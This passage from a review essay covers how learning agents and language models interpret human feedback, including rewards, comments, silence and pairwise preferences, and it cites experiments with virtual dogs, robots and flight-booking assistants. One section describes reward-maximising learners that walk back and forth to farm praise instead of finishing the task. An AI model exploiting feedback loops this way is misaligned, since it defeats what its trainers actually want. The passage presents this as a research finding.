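A score gives an agent no guidance when every attempt earns the same score. That may be why Co-Reyes and colleagues' reward-only agents did worse in the building than in block pushing, where the reward changes with distance. Ordinary training on numerical rewards has a similar problem. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) reports that the language model Qwen2.5-7B, after reinforcement learning on numerical rewards alone, still failed about 29% of its training questions in all four tries.

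Some recent agents make better use of scores recorded from poor behaviour. In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict both the best action and the long-run value of actions in the current task. It improved most on earlier methods when the recorded behaviour was poor. Long-run value is a sum of later rewards, so this approach assumes that the scores can be meaningfully added. That is true by definition for a simulator's rewards, but may not be true for a person's "+1".

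### Three meanings of "+1"

| Reading | What "+1" means | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | One unit of what the principal wants | Collect the largest total |
| Comment on the action | "That was right" | Take the same action whenever the situation recurs |
| Comment relative to current behaviour | "That was better than what you usually do" | Take the action more often, and expect the praise to fade once it is a habit |

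If the agent only has to choose one lever out of several, adding up the numbers and treating them as comments lead to the same choice. The difference appears in tasks with several steps. Take a trainer who gives +1 for each step towards a goal three steps away and −0.5 for each step back. An agent that walks straight there earns 3. An agent that steps forward and back for 100 steps earns

$$50\times 1-50\times 0.5=25.$$

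This is a positive reward cycle, a loop that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain in reward. An agent that collects reward will stay in the loop for as long as it can.

Impatience helps only if it is fairly strong. Suppose the agent values a reward one step later at $\gamma$ times the same reward now. One step from the goal, it can enter and earn 1, or it can turn back, return and then enter, which is worth $-0.5+\gamma+\gamma^2$. The detour is worth more when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.82, and since the agent faces the same choice each time it returns, it never enters. The trainer could remove the loop by giving −1 for each step back. The feedback would then be potential shaping, which adds up to zero around any loop when the agent does not discount.

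If the agent reads the numbers as comments, it has no reason to loop, and the trainer doesn't have to change anything. Suppose the agent expects one comment in ten to be wrong and starts with no idea which way to go from the middle of the route. A +1 for stepping forward makes it 90% sure that forward is right, and a −0.5 for stepping back from the same place raises that to almost 99%. Walking the loop again would only make it more sure that it should go forward, because it treats the scores as evidence and doesn't try to collect a total.

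Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built an agent on this idea, called TAMER. It learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's feedback for action $a$ in situation $s$, and it picks the action with the highest prediction:

$$a=\arg\max_a \hat H(s,a).$$

TAMER ignores possible future feedback when it chooses an action, because a trainer who watches closely has already taken the long-term effects into account. In the example, it compares +1 with −0.5 and steps forward. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, report that an earlier version learned Tetris from people's scores and cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer. TAMER adjusts its parameters while learning, so this isn't in-context adaptation, but a meta-trained agent also has to either count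 future feedback or ignore it.

### Whether people give rewards or comments

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used positive reward cycles to test whether people treat praise as an incentive or as communication. Someone who treats it as an incentive should avoid creating these cycles, or at least remove them once a learner exploits them, while someone who uses it to communicate has no reason to do either.

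Participants taught virtual dogs to follow a path around a garden and into a house, on a nine-tile grid. In the first experiment, 39 people rated every possible step separately, on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. They also said which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would prefer to no feedback. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop of steps that a dog would want to repeat. The result was nearly the same when the scale offered only words, or only physical rewards and punishments.

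In the second experiment, the dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever people did. People praised the correct steps less as it improved, but did not stop. After two days of perfect performance, the dog still earned 0.67 on average for one six-step loop through the garden, on a scale where the largest reward for a step is 1. After seven perfect days the average was 0.19, which Ho and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. A learner that maximises reward would have had plenty of time to find the loop by then.

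The third experiment had three versions with 180 people each, and the learners now responded to the feedback. Some maximised reward, and others treated feedback as evidence about which action was correct. People taught both kinds to stay on the path. The learners that treated feedback as evidence also learned to enter the house, whereas the reward-maximisers often walked back and forth collecting praise. Their teachers didn't cut the praise, and in one version they gave slightly more of it to the learners that planned ahead. Ho and colleagues had checked with simulated trainers that the reward-maximisers could learn the whole task from well-chosen incentives, so the failure came from how people used the scale.

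This is strong evidence against adding up people's scores, at least in small tasks with a clear path, but weaker evidence for any particular kind of comment. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, which neither hypothesis predicted. This second group may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before the rest. An agent that takes their praise to mean "that was the right action" will sometimes conclude that it should walk away from the house.

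### Praise that depends on earlier behaviour

TAMER and the learners in Ho and colleagues' experiments assume that the same action in the same situation deserves the same feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give feedback that way. They told online participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at walking to a goal without crossing a green area. The bad dog walked straight through it, the alright dog took a detour around it, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant saw two walks that matched the description. On the third walk, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared how participants rated the first step of the detour on a scale from −50 to 50.

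| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise from people who had seen worse and punishment from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then continues with its current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions it normally takes there. Suppose the shortest route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the walk through the green area 0. The detour then has an advantage of $6-0=6$ for a dog that always crosses the green area, and $6-10=-4$ for a dog that always takes the shortest route.

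The advantage is zero for a dog that always takes the detour, yet this dog received the harshest feedback in the experiment. However, its scores did not differ significantly from the good dog's. People seem to have judged the step against both what they wanted and what the dog had done before. The experiment shows that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but the advantage function only roughly describes how.

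Still, the formula captures some sensible ways to train. Praise fades as a good action becomes a habit, larger improvements earn more of it, and a trainer can reward a half-right action until the agent masters it and then start to punish it. COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built to benefit from this, changes the policy's weights directly after each piece of feedback $f$:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

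where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the agent converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. A trainer with a game controller taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones and failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. One of these failures happened because TAMER takes each number as a fixed value. The trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball with many quick rewards, which added up to a large number, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed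 still and received a single +1. It then drove off, because the small reward had lowered its estimate of what staying was worth, whereas with COACH any praise strengthens the action.

The robot results are qualitative, and the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how each algorithm worked. Still, they suggest that an agent needs a record of its past behavior in its context to tell whether "+1" means "correct" or "better than before". A meta-trained agent with a full history has that record, but an agent that receives only its latest attempt and score does not.

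### When the trainer says nothing

Trainers often give no feedback on an action. TAMER makes no update in that case, since the person may be distracted or may have left satisfied. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) note that earlier studies of TAMER found that people give plenty of feedback at first and very little later. Their own study, with 561 participants, recorded the faces of museum visitors as they trained a game-playing agent. In a later simulation, an agent could learn from feedback that a network predicted from the facial expressions alone.

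Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that silence is often informative in itself. A dog trainer who gives treats for correct actions and never punishes says "wrong" by withholding the treat. In their model, the trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent after one that seems incorrect with probability $\mu^-$. The probability of silence is then

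$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{correct})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ +\varepsilon\mu^-,\qquad P(\text{silence}\mid\text{incorrect})=\varepsilon\mu^+ +(1-\varepsilon)\mu^-.$$

The table shows the probability that the agent should assign to an action being correct after the trainer says nothing, given $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a prior probability of 0.5.

| Trainer's style | $\mu^+$ | $\mu^-$ | Chance that the action was correct |
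|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Comments on nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% |

Loftin and colleagues counted these styles in online studies where people taught an agent to chase away approaching objects. Of 227 sessions with volunteers, some of whom came from dog-training groups, 125 were mostly praise, 93 had comments on nearly everything, and only six were mostly punishment. Among paid online workers, who earned a bonus if the agent learned well, about 86% of sessions had frequent praise and punishment, and 11% were mostly praise. An agent tuned to one of these groups would misinterpret feedback from many people in the other.

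People may also praise work that doesn't deserve it. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people equal numbers of successes and clear failures by a robot arm. The average ratio of positive to negative comments was 1.7 when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cute one, a difference that could be chance ($p=0.061$). If a trainer praises nine out of ten good actions but also four out of ten bad ones, and criticises the rest, praise raises the odds that an action was good by a factor of only 2.25, while criticism lowers them by a factor of six. To compensate, Eggers and colleagues randomly turned some of an overgenerous trainer's praise into criticism. Their program identifies overgenerous trainers by checking the task's true reward, which an agent cannot do when the goal is hidden from it.

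### Working out which trainer it has

Loftin and colleagues also built an agent, I-SABL, that infers the trainer's style during training. Once explicit feedback has established the right action in some situations, the agent can infer whether the trainer tends to stay silent after right actions or wrong ones, and use this to interpret silence in other situations. In their user studies, the algorithms that accounted for training style learned from less feedback than algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward. Loftin and colleagues specified I-SABL's possible styles by hand, and these styles only cover how often trainers give feedback. The test task had no sequences of steps, so a positive reward cycle could not arise.

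Meta-training with varied teachers, which can prepare an agent to judge how reliable a new one is, could also prepare it for different styles. If each training episode has a hidden style $z$ as well as a hidden goal $g$, the best policy acts on

$$p(g\mid h)=\sum_z p(g,z\mid h),$$

which means that it weighs every reading of the feedback by how well that reading fits the history. Suppose that half the training trainers mostly praise and half mostly punish, with the numbers from the table. If the first action meets with silence, the agent learns nothing. If the second earns praise, the odds are nine to one that this trainer mostly praises, and the earlier silence now means that the first action was probably wrong (79%). The styles could also include trainers who reward any step along the path and trainers whose praise fades with progress.

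None of the studies discussed here meta-trained an agent on such a mix. The result would depend on whether the simulated styles resemble real ones. Researchers can easily leave out a real style, as Ho and colleagues' unexpected second group shows.

### Language models that see their scores

Large language models can improve their answers using scores in their input, even without special training. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a task, scored its answer, and then prompted it again with every earlier answer and its score. They labeled each score "Reward" and included no verbal criticism. In one version, they alternated between asking for an answer unlike the previous ones and asking for the best answer the model could give in light of the scores.

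Song and colleagues tested the method on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems at least once in 50 attempts when it saw its earlier answers and scores, and 49% when the attempts were independent. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers, reached 47%, and Reflexion, in which it writes down lessons from each attempt, reached 44%. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments that awards points for subgoals, GPT-4.1 mini did about 20% better with the scores than with the other methods.

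On the mathematics competitions AIME and HMMT, the results were more mixed:

| Model and test | Single answer | Scores in the input | Best of Self-Refine and Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 9.1% | 33.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 22.5% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with long reasoning, HMMT | 52.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with long reasoning, AIME | 66.6% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

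The paper describes the method as better in all settings, but scores were no better than written self-criticism for the model that already reasons at length.

Extra attempts alone do not explain the result on the Game of 24, since the comparison used just as many independent attempts. To test whether the model benefited only from seeing its old answers and avoiding them, Song and colleagues asked for a different answer each time without showing any scores. This did significantly worse. Setting all the scores to zero also hurt, but that result is harder to interpret because zeros also signal that every answer so far has failed. Shuffling the real scores among the answers would be a stricter test, since the model would see the same numbers but could learn nothing from them.

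In the Game of 24, the scores came from GPT-4.1 itself, which rated how likely each step was to lead to 24, so they contained nothing the model could not have worked out alone. In another experiment, which comes closer to a hidden goal, the model had to reproduce the abstracts of scientific papers that appeared after its training data ended. The score measured how much of the real wording its answer contained, which gave the model information about the target that it lacked. Independent attempts and Reflexion soon stopped improving, while the model that saw its scores kept improving over 200 rounds. The number of rounds also shows how slowly a model learns a text from a single number, and a longer answer can raise this kind of score just by including more words.

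Extra attempts in one context do not always help. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that a failed attempt in the context can make small language models more likely to repeat it. Training can improve how models respond to failure. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths questions with several attempts at each. This model learned to refine its answers after a failure, while a version trained with one attempt per question gained little from extra attempts.

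In these experiments, programs or language models gave the scores, mostly for a whole answer. If a person praised a language model step by step, the model would have to treat the praise either as something to accumulate or as evidence of what the person wants. Song and colleagues' label "Reward" encourages it to do the first.

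## Comparisons between two attempts as feedback

A person who says which of two attempts was better doesn't have to keep to a scale, and the agent doesn't have to decide whether to add the answers up. In exchange, each answer carries at most one bit and does not say how much better the winner was. Most work on comparisons uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the exponential formula for feedback with two options and $\beta=1$:

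$$P(\xi\succ\xi')=\sigma\big(R(\xi)-R(\xi')\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\xi\succ\xi'$ means that the person prefers attempt $\xi$ to attempt $\xi'$, and $R$ is the total reward under their goal. In this model, people answer inconsistently mostly when the two attempts are nearly equal. Wilde and colleagues note that some systems let people answer "about equal" in such cases.

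### A choice at every step or one at the end

Dong and colleagues' method, in-context preference-based reinforcement learning, gives a transformer a record of comparisons from a new task, in one of two forms:

$$D^I=\{s_h,(a_h,a_h',y_h)\}_{h=1}^{H},\qquad D^T=\{\xi,\xi',y\}.$$

In the first, a label $y_h$ at each of $H$ steps marks the better of two possible actions in situation $s_h$. In the second, a single label marks the better of two complete attempts.

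The supervised version of the method keeps the objective of the decision-pretrained transformer, so it still needs the best action for every training task. Dong and colleagues treat this version mainly as a check that comparisons contain enough information. They then developed a separate method for each kind of record, and these methods need neither rewards nor best actions.

### Training on step-by-step comparisons

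The step-wise method is called In-Context Preference Optimization (ICPO). Its derivation starts from an imaginary function $A(s,a\mid D)$ that scores actions in the light of the record $D$. A good policy $\pi$ would choose actions with high scores without moving too far from a reference policy $\pi_b$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a\mid D)\big]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b\big).$$

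The KL divergence measures the distance between the two policies, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the reference holds the policy back. The solution is

$$\pi(a\mid s,D)=\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(A(s,a\mid D)/\eta\big)}{Z(s,D)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$A(s,a\mid D)=\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s,D)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}+\log Z(s,D)\right].$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of the preferred action $a^+$ and the rejected action $a^-$. The unknown $Z$ is the same for both, so it cancels:

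$$P(a^+\succ a^-)=\sigma\left(\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s,D)}{\pi_b(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s,D)}{\pi_b(a^-\mid s)}\right]\right).$$

The policy can therefore do the scoring itself, and training only has to make the observed choices likely. Direct preference optimization, a common method for tuning language models, uses the same step.

At this point the paper prints a ratio of logarithms, $\log\pi/\log\pi_b$, where the derivation gives the logarithm of a ratio. This must be a misprint. Dong and colleagues use a reference policy that picks every action equally often, so $\log\pi_b$ is the same negative number for all actions. Dividing by it would reverse the sign and train the agent to take the rejected action. In the correct version the reference policy drops out, which leaves the paper's final objective:

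$$\max_\theta\sum\log\sigma\Big(\eta\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s,D)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s,D)\big]\Big).$$

The added weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, stops the policy from widening the gap between the preferred and rejected actions by making both less likely. Suppose there are five actions, each with a probability of 20%, and training cuts the preferred one to 10% and the rejected one to 6%. With $\lambda=1$ this counts as an improvement because the gap has widened, although the agent now mostly takes other actions. With $\lambda=0.5$ it counts as a setback. For a robot arm with continuous actions, Dong and colleagues instead put a weight on the preferred action, and larger weights worked better.

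### Turning one choice into many rewards

One label for two whole attempts does not show which steps were good. In-Context Reward Generation (ICRG) estimates a reward for each step and leaves the rest to an ordinary in-context learner:

1. A reward network $R_\psi(s,a\mid D^T)$ reads a pair of attempts and the label, and estimates the reward of any single step. Training maximises the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice:

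$$\log\sigma\Big(\sum_h R_\psi(s_h^+,a_h^+\mid D^T)-\sum_h R_\psi(s_h^-,a_h^-\mid D^T)\Big).$$

2. The network adds estimated rewards to all the training attempts.
3. A second transformer learns from these attempts. It imitates actions more strongly the better they seem, so it can learn from mediocre behaviour.
4. In a new task, the reward network reads one labelled pair and adds rewards to a third attempt. The second transformer takes that attempt as its record and acts.

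The objective only requires the estimated rewards to put the two attempts in the right order, and many different rewards would do so. The network could also score well by giving a high reward to anything that resembles the winning attempt, without inferring why that attempt won, because its input already includes the choice it has to predict.

### The dark room and the robot arm

Dong and colleagues tested both methods in DarkRoom, the 10-by-10 room that Lee and colleagues had used, with 80 goals for training and 20 others for testing. They also used Meta-World's reach task, in which a robot arm moves its hand to a point in space, with 45 training targets and five test targets. They compared the methods with the decision-pretrained transformer, which had rewards in its record and was trained on the best actions, and with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Soft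 actor-critic trained from scratch on each test task for 1,000 episodes, while the preference-trained agents had at most three recorded attempts.

With step-by-step comparisons in DarkRoom, the reward-trained transformer did best overall, but the preference-trained agents matched it when the recorded behaviour was fairly good. ICPO did about as well as the supervised version, although it was trained without best-action labels. In the reach task, ICPO beat both the supervised version and the reward-trained transformer. Dong and colleagues suggest that action labels are less informative when actions are continuous.

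The reach result is hard to interpret because the paper lists the target position among the agent's observations. If that is accurate, the goal isn't hidden, and an agent could do well without using the comparisons. Removing the comparisons from the input, as Wang and colleagues did with rewards, would show whether the agent uses them.

The simulated step-by-step labels also come close to telling the agent what to do. A program generates them from $A^*$, the advantage function of an agent that acts perfectly:

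$$P(a\succ a')=\sigma\big(A^*(s,a)-A^*(s,a')\big).$$

If the agent earns one unit for every step it spends on the goal square, a step towards the goal is worth two units more than a step away. The label is then correct 88% of the time. After each comparison the simulated agent takes the preferred action, so the record also contains a path that tends towards the goal. A person would need to know the best route from every square to give such labels. This feedback is evaluative in form, but it contains much of the information that a correction or a demonstration would.

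Whole attempts were harder to learn from. In DarkRoom, if neither attempt reaches the goal, both earn zero and the label is random. In the reach task, ICRG did better than the recorded behaviour when that behaviour was poor or middling, and it consistently beat the supervised version. It also beat soft actor-critic, but ICRG had already trained on 5,000 labelled pairs from each of the 45 training tasks, so this result doesn't show that three attempts contain as much information as 1,000 episodes.

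With the same number of pairs per task, the 80 DarkRoom training goals require 400,000 comparisons. A person judging one every ten seconds would need about 1,100 hours. Dong and colleagues propose using language models instead. When they told GPT-4.1 the goal, it picked the better attempt in all 100 test pairs, but several smaller Qwen models did poorly because they miscounted the steps spent at the goal.

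A simpler experiment gives cleaner evidence that a transformer can infer a goal from choices. In a dueling bandit, an agent tries two slot-machine arms at a time and learns only which one won. With 20 arms and 200 comparisons, ICPO found good arms much faster than Double Thompson Sampling, a strong algorithm designed for this problem. The training records compared random pairs of arms, so they contained no search strategy for the agent to copy. ICPO did better partly because it had learned during meta-training how the arms' payoffs were related.

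All these labels contain errors that follow a Bradley–Terry model, in both training and testing, so the agents can learn to allow for an occasional wrong label.

### Ten questions with some wrong answers

ANOLE, an earlier system, chooses its own questions and allows for wrong answers. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, first trained a policy on many tasks with ordinary rewards. The policy's input includes a code of five numbers that represents the task, so a new code changes the agent's behaviour without changing its weights. A second network, built on the Bradley–Terry model, predicts which of two recorded attempts would be preferred under a given code.

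For a new task, ANOLE draws a pool of candidate codes and asks a person to compare ten pairs of recordings. It then uses the code that disagrees with the fewest answers. Ren and colleagues treat this as a Rényi–Ulam game, in which one player asks yes-or-no questions to guess what another has in mind, and some answers may be false.

To choose its questions, ANOLE gives every candidate a weight. If the system asks $K$ questions in total and tolerates $E$ errors, a candidate that has disagreed with $e$ of the first $k$ answers has the weight

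$$w=\sum_{\ell=0}^{E-e}\binom{K-k}{\ell}.$$

This is the number of ways the remaining answers could contain errors without taking the candidate over the limit. The total over all candidates is called Berlekamp's volume. With ten questions and two tolerated errors, each candidate starts at 56. After the first answer, candidates that agree with it drop to 46 and those that disagree drop to 10. A system that treated every answer as correct would drop the second group to zero. ANOLE queries the pair whose less helpful answer would leave the smallest total.

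Tolerating errors limits how finely the system can distinguish between goals. Ten perfect answers could single out one candidate among 1,024, but ANOLE allows for two errors, so its pool holds only 18 candidates.

The tests used simulated walking and running robots with a hidden direction, speed or destination. A program answered the questions and flipped each answer with a probability of 20%. ANOLE did better than a greedy search that, when choosing questions, ignored any candidate that disagreed with even one answer. The two methods did equally well without errors, but errors reduced the greedy search's performance much more. ANOLE also beat two recurrent networks that had learned to read comparisons, one of them from training data with deliberate errors. Counting disagreements worked better than these networks even when the questions were chosen at random. Meta-training on noisy answers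 therefore does not guarantee that an agent will learn to handle them well.

At an error rate of 20%, more than two of the ten answers are wrong about a third of the time, so the errors often exceed the two that ANOLE tolerates. In a trial with human feedback, the error rate was 6.2%, and performance improved. At that rate, there are two or fewer errors in about 98% of cases if the errors are independent. But the goal in the trial was an arrow on the screen, and people may answer less consistently when they judge by their own tastes.

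### Adapting to a new person's tastes

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) examines whether a transformer can predict the choices of someone unlike the people in its training data. Each option has known features $\phi$, such as its price and speed, and person $i$ weighs them by a hidden vector $\theta_i$, so the reward is $\phi^\top\theta_i$. The transformer is given some of the person's choices and predicts the next one.

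Sun and colleagues argue that choices alone cannot be enough, even with unlimited data. Their proof covers a network with one layer of linear attention, which averages the observed choices and applies a fixed linear map to the result. Suppose someone gives price a weight of 4 and speed a weight of 1, and the options in each comparison differ by one unit in only one of them. They pick the cheaper option 98% of the time and the faster one 73% of the time. The network averages these choices, counting each as +1 or −1, and gets 0.96 for price and 0.46 for speed. Price therefore seems about twice as important as speed, when it is actually four times as important.

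The choices do contain the missing information. Running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards on 98% and 73% recovers the reward differences of 4 and 1, and Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons can reveal the size of such differences. The paper's own proof therefore shows a limit of this simple network, but it does not support the broader claim that adaptation is impossible even for expressive transformers.

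Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long people take to answer, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. In the standard model of such decisions, evidence for one option or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. If $z$ is the choice (+1 or −1) and $t$ the time it takes, the difference in reward is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

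In the example, the average times are 0.12 for price and 0.23 for speed, and the formula gives 4 and 1. A fixed linear map can use these values without distorting them.

The table shows how often the models predicted choices correctly for people similar to those in training and for people unlike them. The food data come from 42 people who made 60 to 200 choices each, and the models received 16 of a person's choices before predicting.

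| Data and model | Similar people, choices only | Different people, choices only | Similar people, choices and times | Different people, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear attention | 93.6% | 78.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, GPT-2 | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Response times clearly help in the simulation and help somewhat with real choices. But GPT-2's performance dropped the most when it had only the choices, even though it is not limited to a linear map. The simulated training data covered two groups of people and the test used a third, so the drop may have come from a lack of similar people in training. Training on more varied people might bring the same improvement without response times.

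The method handles inconsistent answers by averaging over several people who answer the same questions and are assumed to share the same tastes. A single principal who answers each question once gives it nothing to average. A delay caused by distraction would also look like indifference, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably.

### Teaching a language model to make educated guesses

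*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studied whether language models can learn a user's tastes from the user's choices. It adapted a flight-booking task from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), where users make requests in words. The new version has five rounds. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. Each choice provides two comparisons, because the user prefers the chosen flight to both of the others.

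A simulated user has one of five attitudes to each of four features: departure time, duration, stops and price. Excluding the user who is indifferent to all four, there are $5^4-1=624$ possible users. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts with all of them equally likely and eliminates those who would have chosen a different flight. It then averages the preferences of the rest and recommends the flight that fits best. Its accuracy on new flights is 58% after one round and 81% after five.

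Language models learned much less. After five rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini 42%, compared with 33% for guessing. People who took the assistant's role reached 47%. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, stayed at 37% even after 30 rounds. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

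Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 conversations in one of two ways. In the first, the assistant always recommends the flight the user wants, which is essentially Lee and colleagues' objective in words. In the second, called Bayesian teaching, the assistant gives the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which is often wrong in early rounds. The table shows the final accuracy of Gemma 2 9B after training only on flights.

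| Task | No fine-tuning | Taught with correct answers | Bayesian teaching | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (Gemma trained on shopping) |

The wrong guesses are better to train on because the model can work them out from the conversation. In early rounds, the correct answer depends on tastes the user has not yet revealed. With enough data, the correct answers for many users should average out to the same best guesses, as Ortega and colleagues' argument implies. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more conversations, so noise in the correct answers may not be the full explanation.

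They also tested the models on the choices of 500 people, who first stated their preferences and then chose flights. Every system was less accurate on this test, because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The models without fine-tuning started well, since many people do want cheap flights, but did not improve from round to round. The fine-tuned models did improve, and those trained with Bayesian teaching did better than the Bayesian Assistant that had taught them.

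The Bayesian Assistant treats every choice as error-free, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the user's true preferences. The language models learned only an approximation of this rule, and the approximation tolerated mistakes better. A Bayesian program that used the Bradley–Terry model would have been a fairer comparison, since it would also allow for mistakes.

### Whether the model acts on what it has inferred

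Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the same fine-tuned models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. Gemma with Bayesian teaching made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version taught with correct answers. Neither figure changed significantly when one of the user's choices was random, but both fell significantly when three were.

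Tsvilodub and colleagues then changed the models' beliefs directly. They averaged a model's internal activity over conversations that strongly suggested one preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, and blended this pattern into its activity in other conversations. If the model acts on its beliefs, its recommendation should change when the Bayesian Assistant's would and otherwise stay the same. The model with Bayesian teaching passed this test 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the other model, which is close to chance.

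The researchers also read each model's beliefs from its internal activity and let the Bayesian Assistant's formula choose the flight. This raised agreement only from 84% to 86% for the model with Bayesian teaching, but from 69% to 78% for the model taught with correct answers. The second model's mistakes therefore came partly from misjudging the user's tastes and partly from failing to use what it had inferred, and its recommendations alone would not have been enough to distinguish the two.

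## Feedback and demonstrations compared in experiments

A fair comparison between kinds of feedback keeps the task fixed and changes only the signal. Co-Reyes and colleagues did this in their six-room building and found that directional corrections helped far more than yes-or-no messages. The clearest comparison between language and demonstrations comes from experiments in which people taught other people.

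### Teaching people with words or examples

In *Show or tell?* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues paired 416 online participants as teachers and learners in a game. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a character and collect objects, each worth +1 or −1. The objects were pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Both participants saw these features, but only the teacher saw the values. After each round, some teachers typed a message, and the others replayed the round themselves while the learner watched. Because the learner had already made an attempt, a message could serve as a correction.

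A hidden rule set the values. The simplest rule depended on one feature (pink objects are good), the next combined two (solid pink and hollow blue objects are good), and the hardest used all three. At the end, learners judged each of the eight possible objects. According to the regression in the paper, language multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by

$$\exp\big(2\,[\,0.38+0.11\,(c-3.67)\,]\big),$$

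where $c$ measures the complexity of the rule and equals 1, 4 or 6. This gives a factor of about 1.2 for the simplest rule, 2.3 for the next and 3.6 for the hardest. If demonstrations brought a learner to 60% correct on the hardest rule, language would bring the same learner to about 84%.

Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. If the teacher happened to collect mostly triangles, for example, the learner might conclude that triangles are good. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak ($p=0.045$), but a plausible reason for it is that several rules usually fit the particular objects in a demonstration.

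In a second experiment, with 568 participants, Sumers and colleagues hid the features from some of the teachers, who saw only where the good and bad objects were. Without the features, teachers who used language could not write "solid pink" and had to describe locations instead, such as "top left the top 2 are negative". Their learners did much worse when the rule combined two features. Hiding the features made little difference to demonstrations. Most demonstrators played as well as they could, which did not require knowing what the objects looked like to the learner, and 75% of their replays earned the highest possible score.

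Teachers could still have put all the necessary information in their messages. One typed out the value of every object in every round, but most people found this too laborious. Demonstrations, by contrast, leave more of the work to the learner. With the two-feature rule, teachers found demonstrating easy, while their learners found the game hard. Teachers and learners who used language agreed about how difficult it was.

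Language can fail badly, as it did in an earlier version of the game. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, gave objects values from −10 to 10 and tested 164 pairs. The table shows the learners' average total scores.

| Teaching method | Teacher sees what the learner sees | Teacher sees only the values |
|---|---|---|
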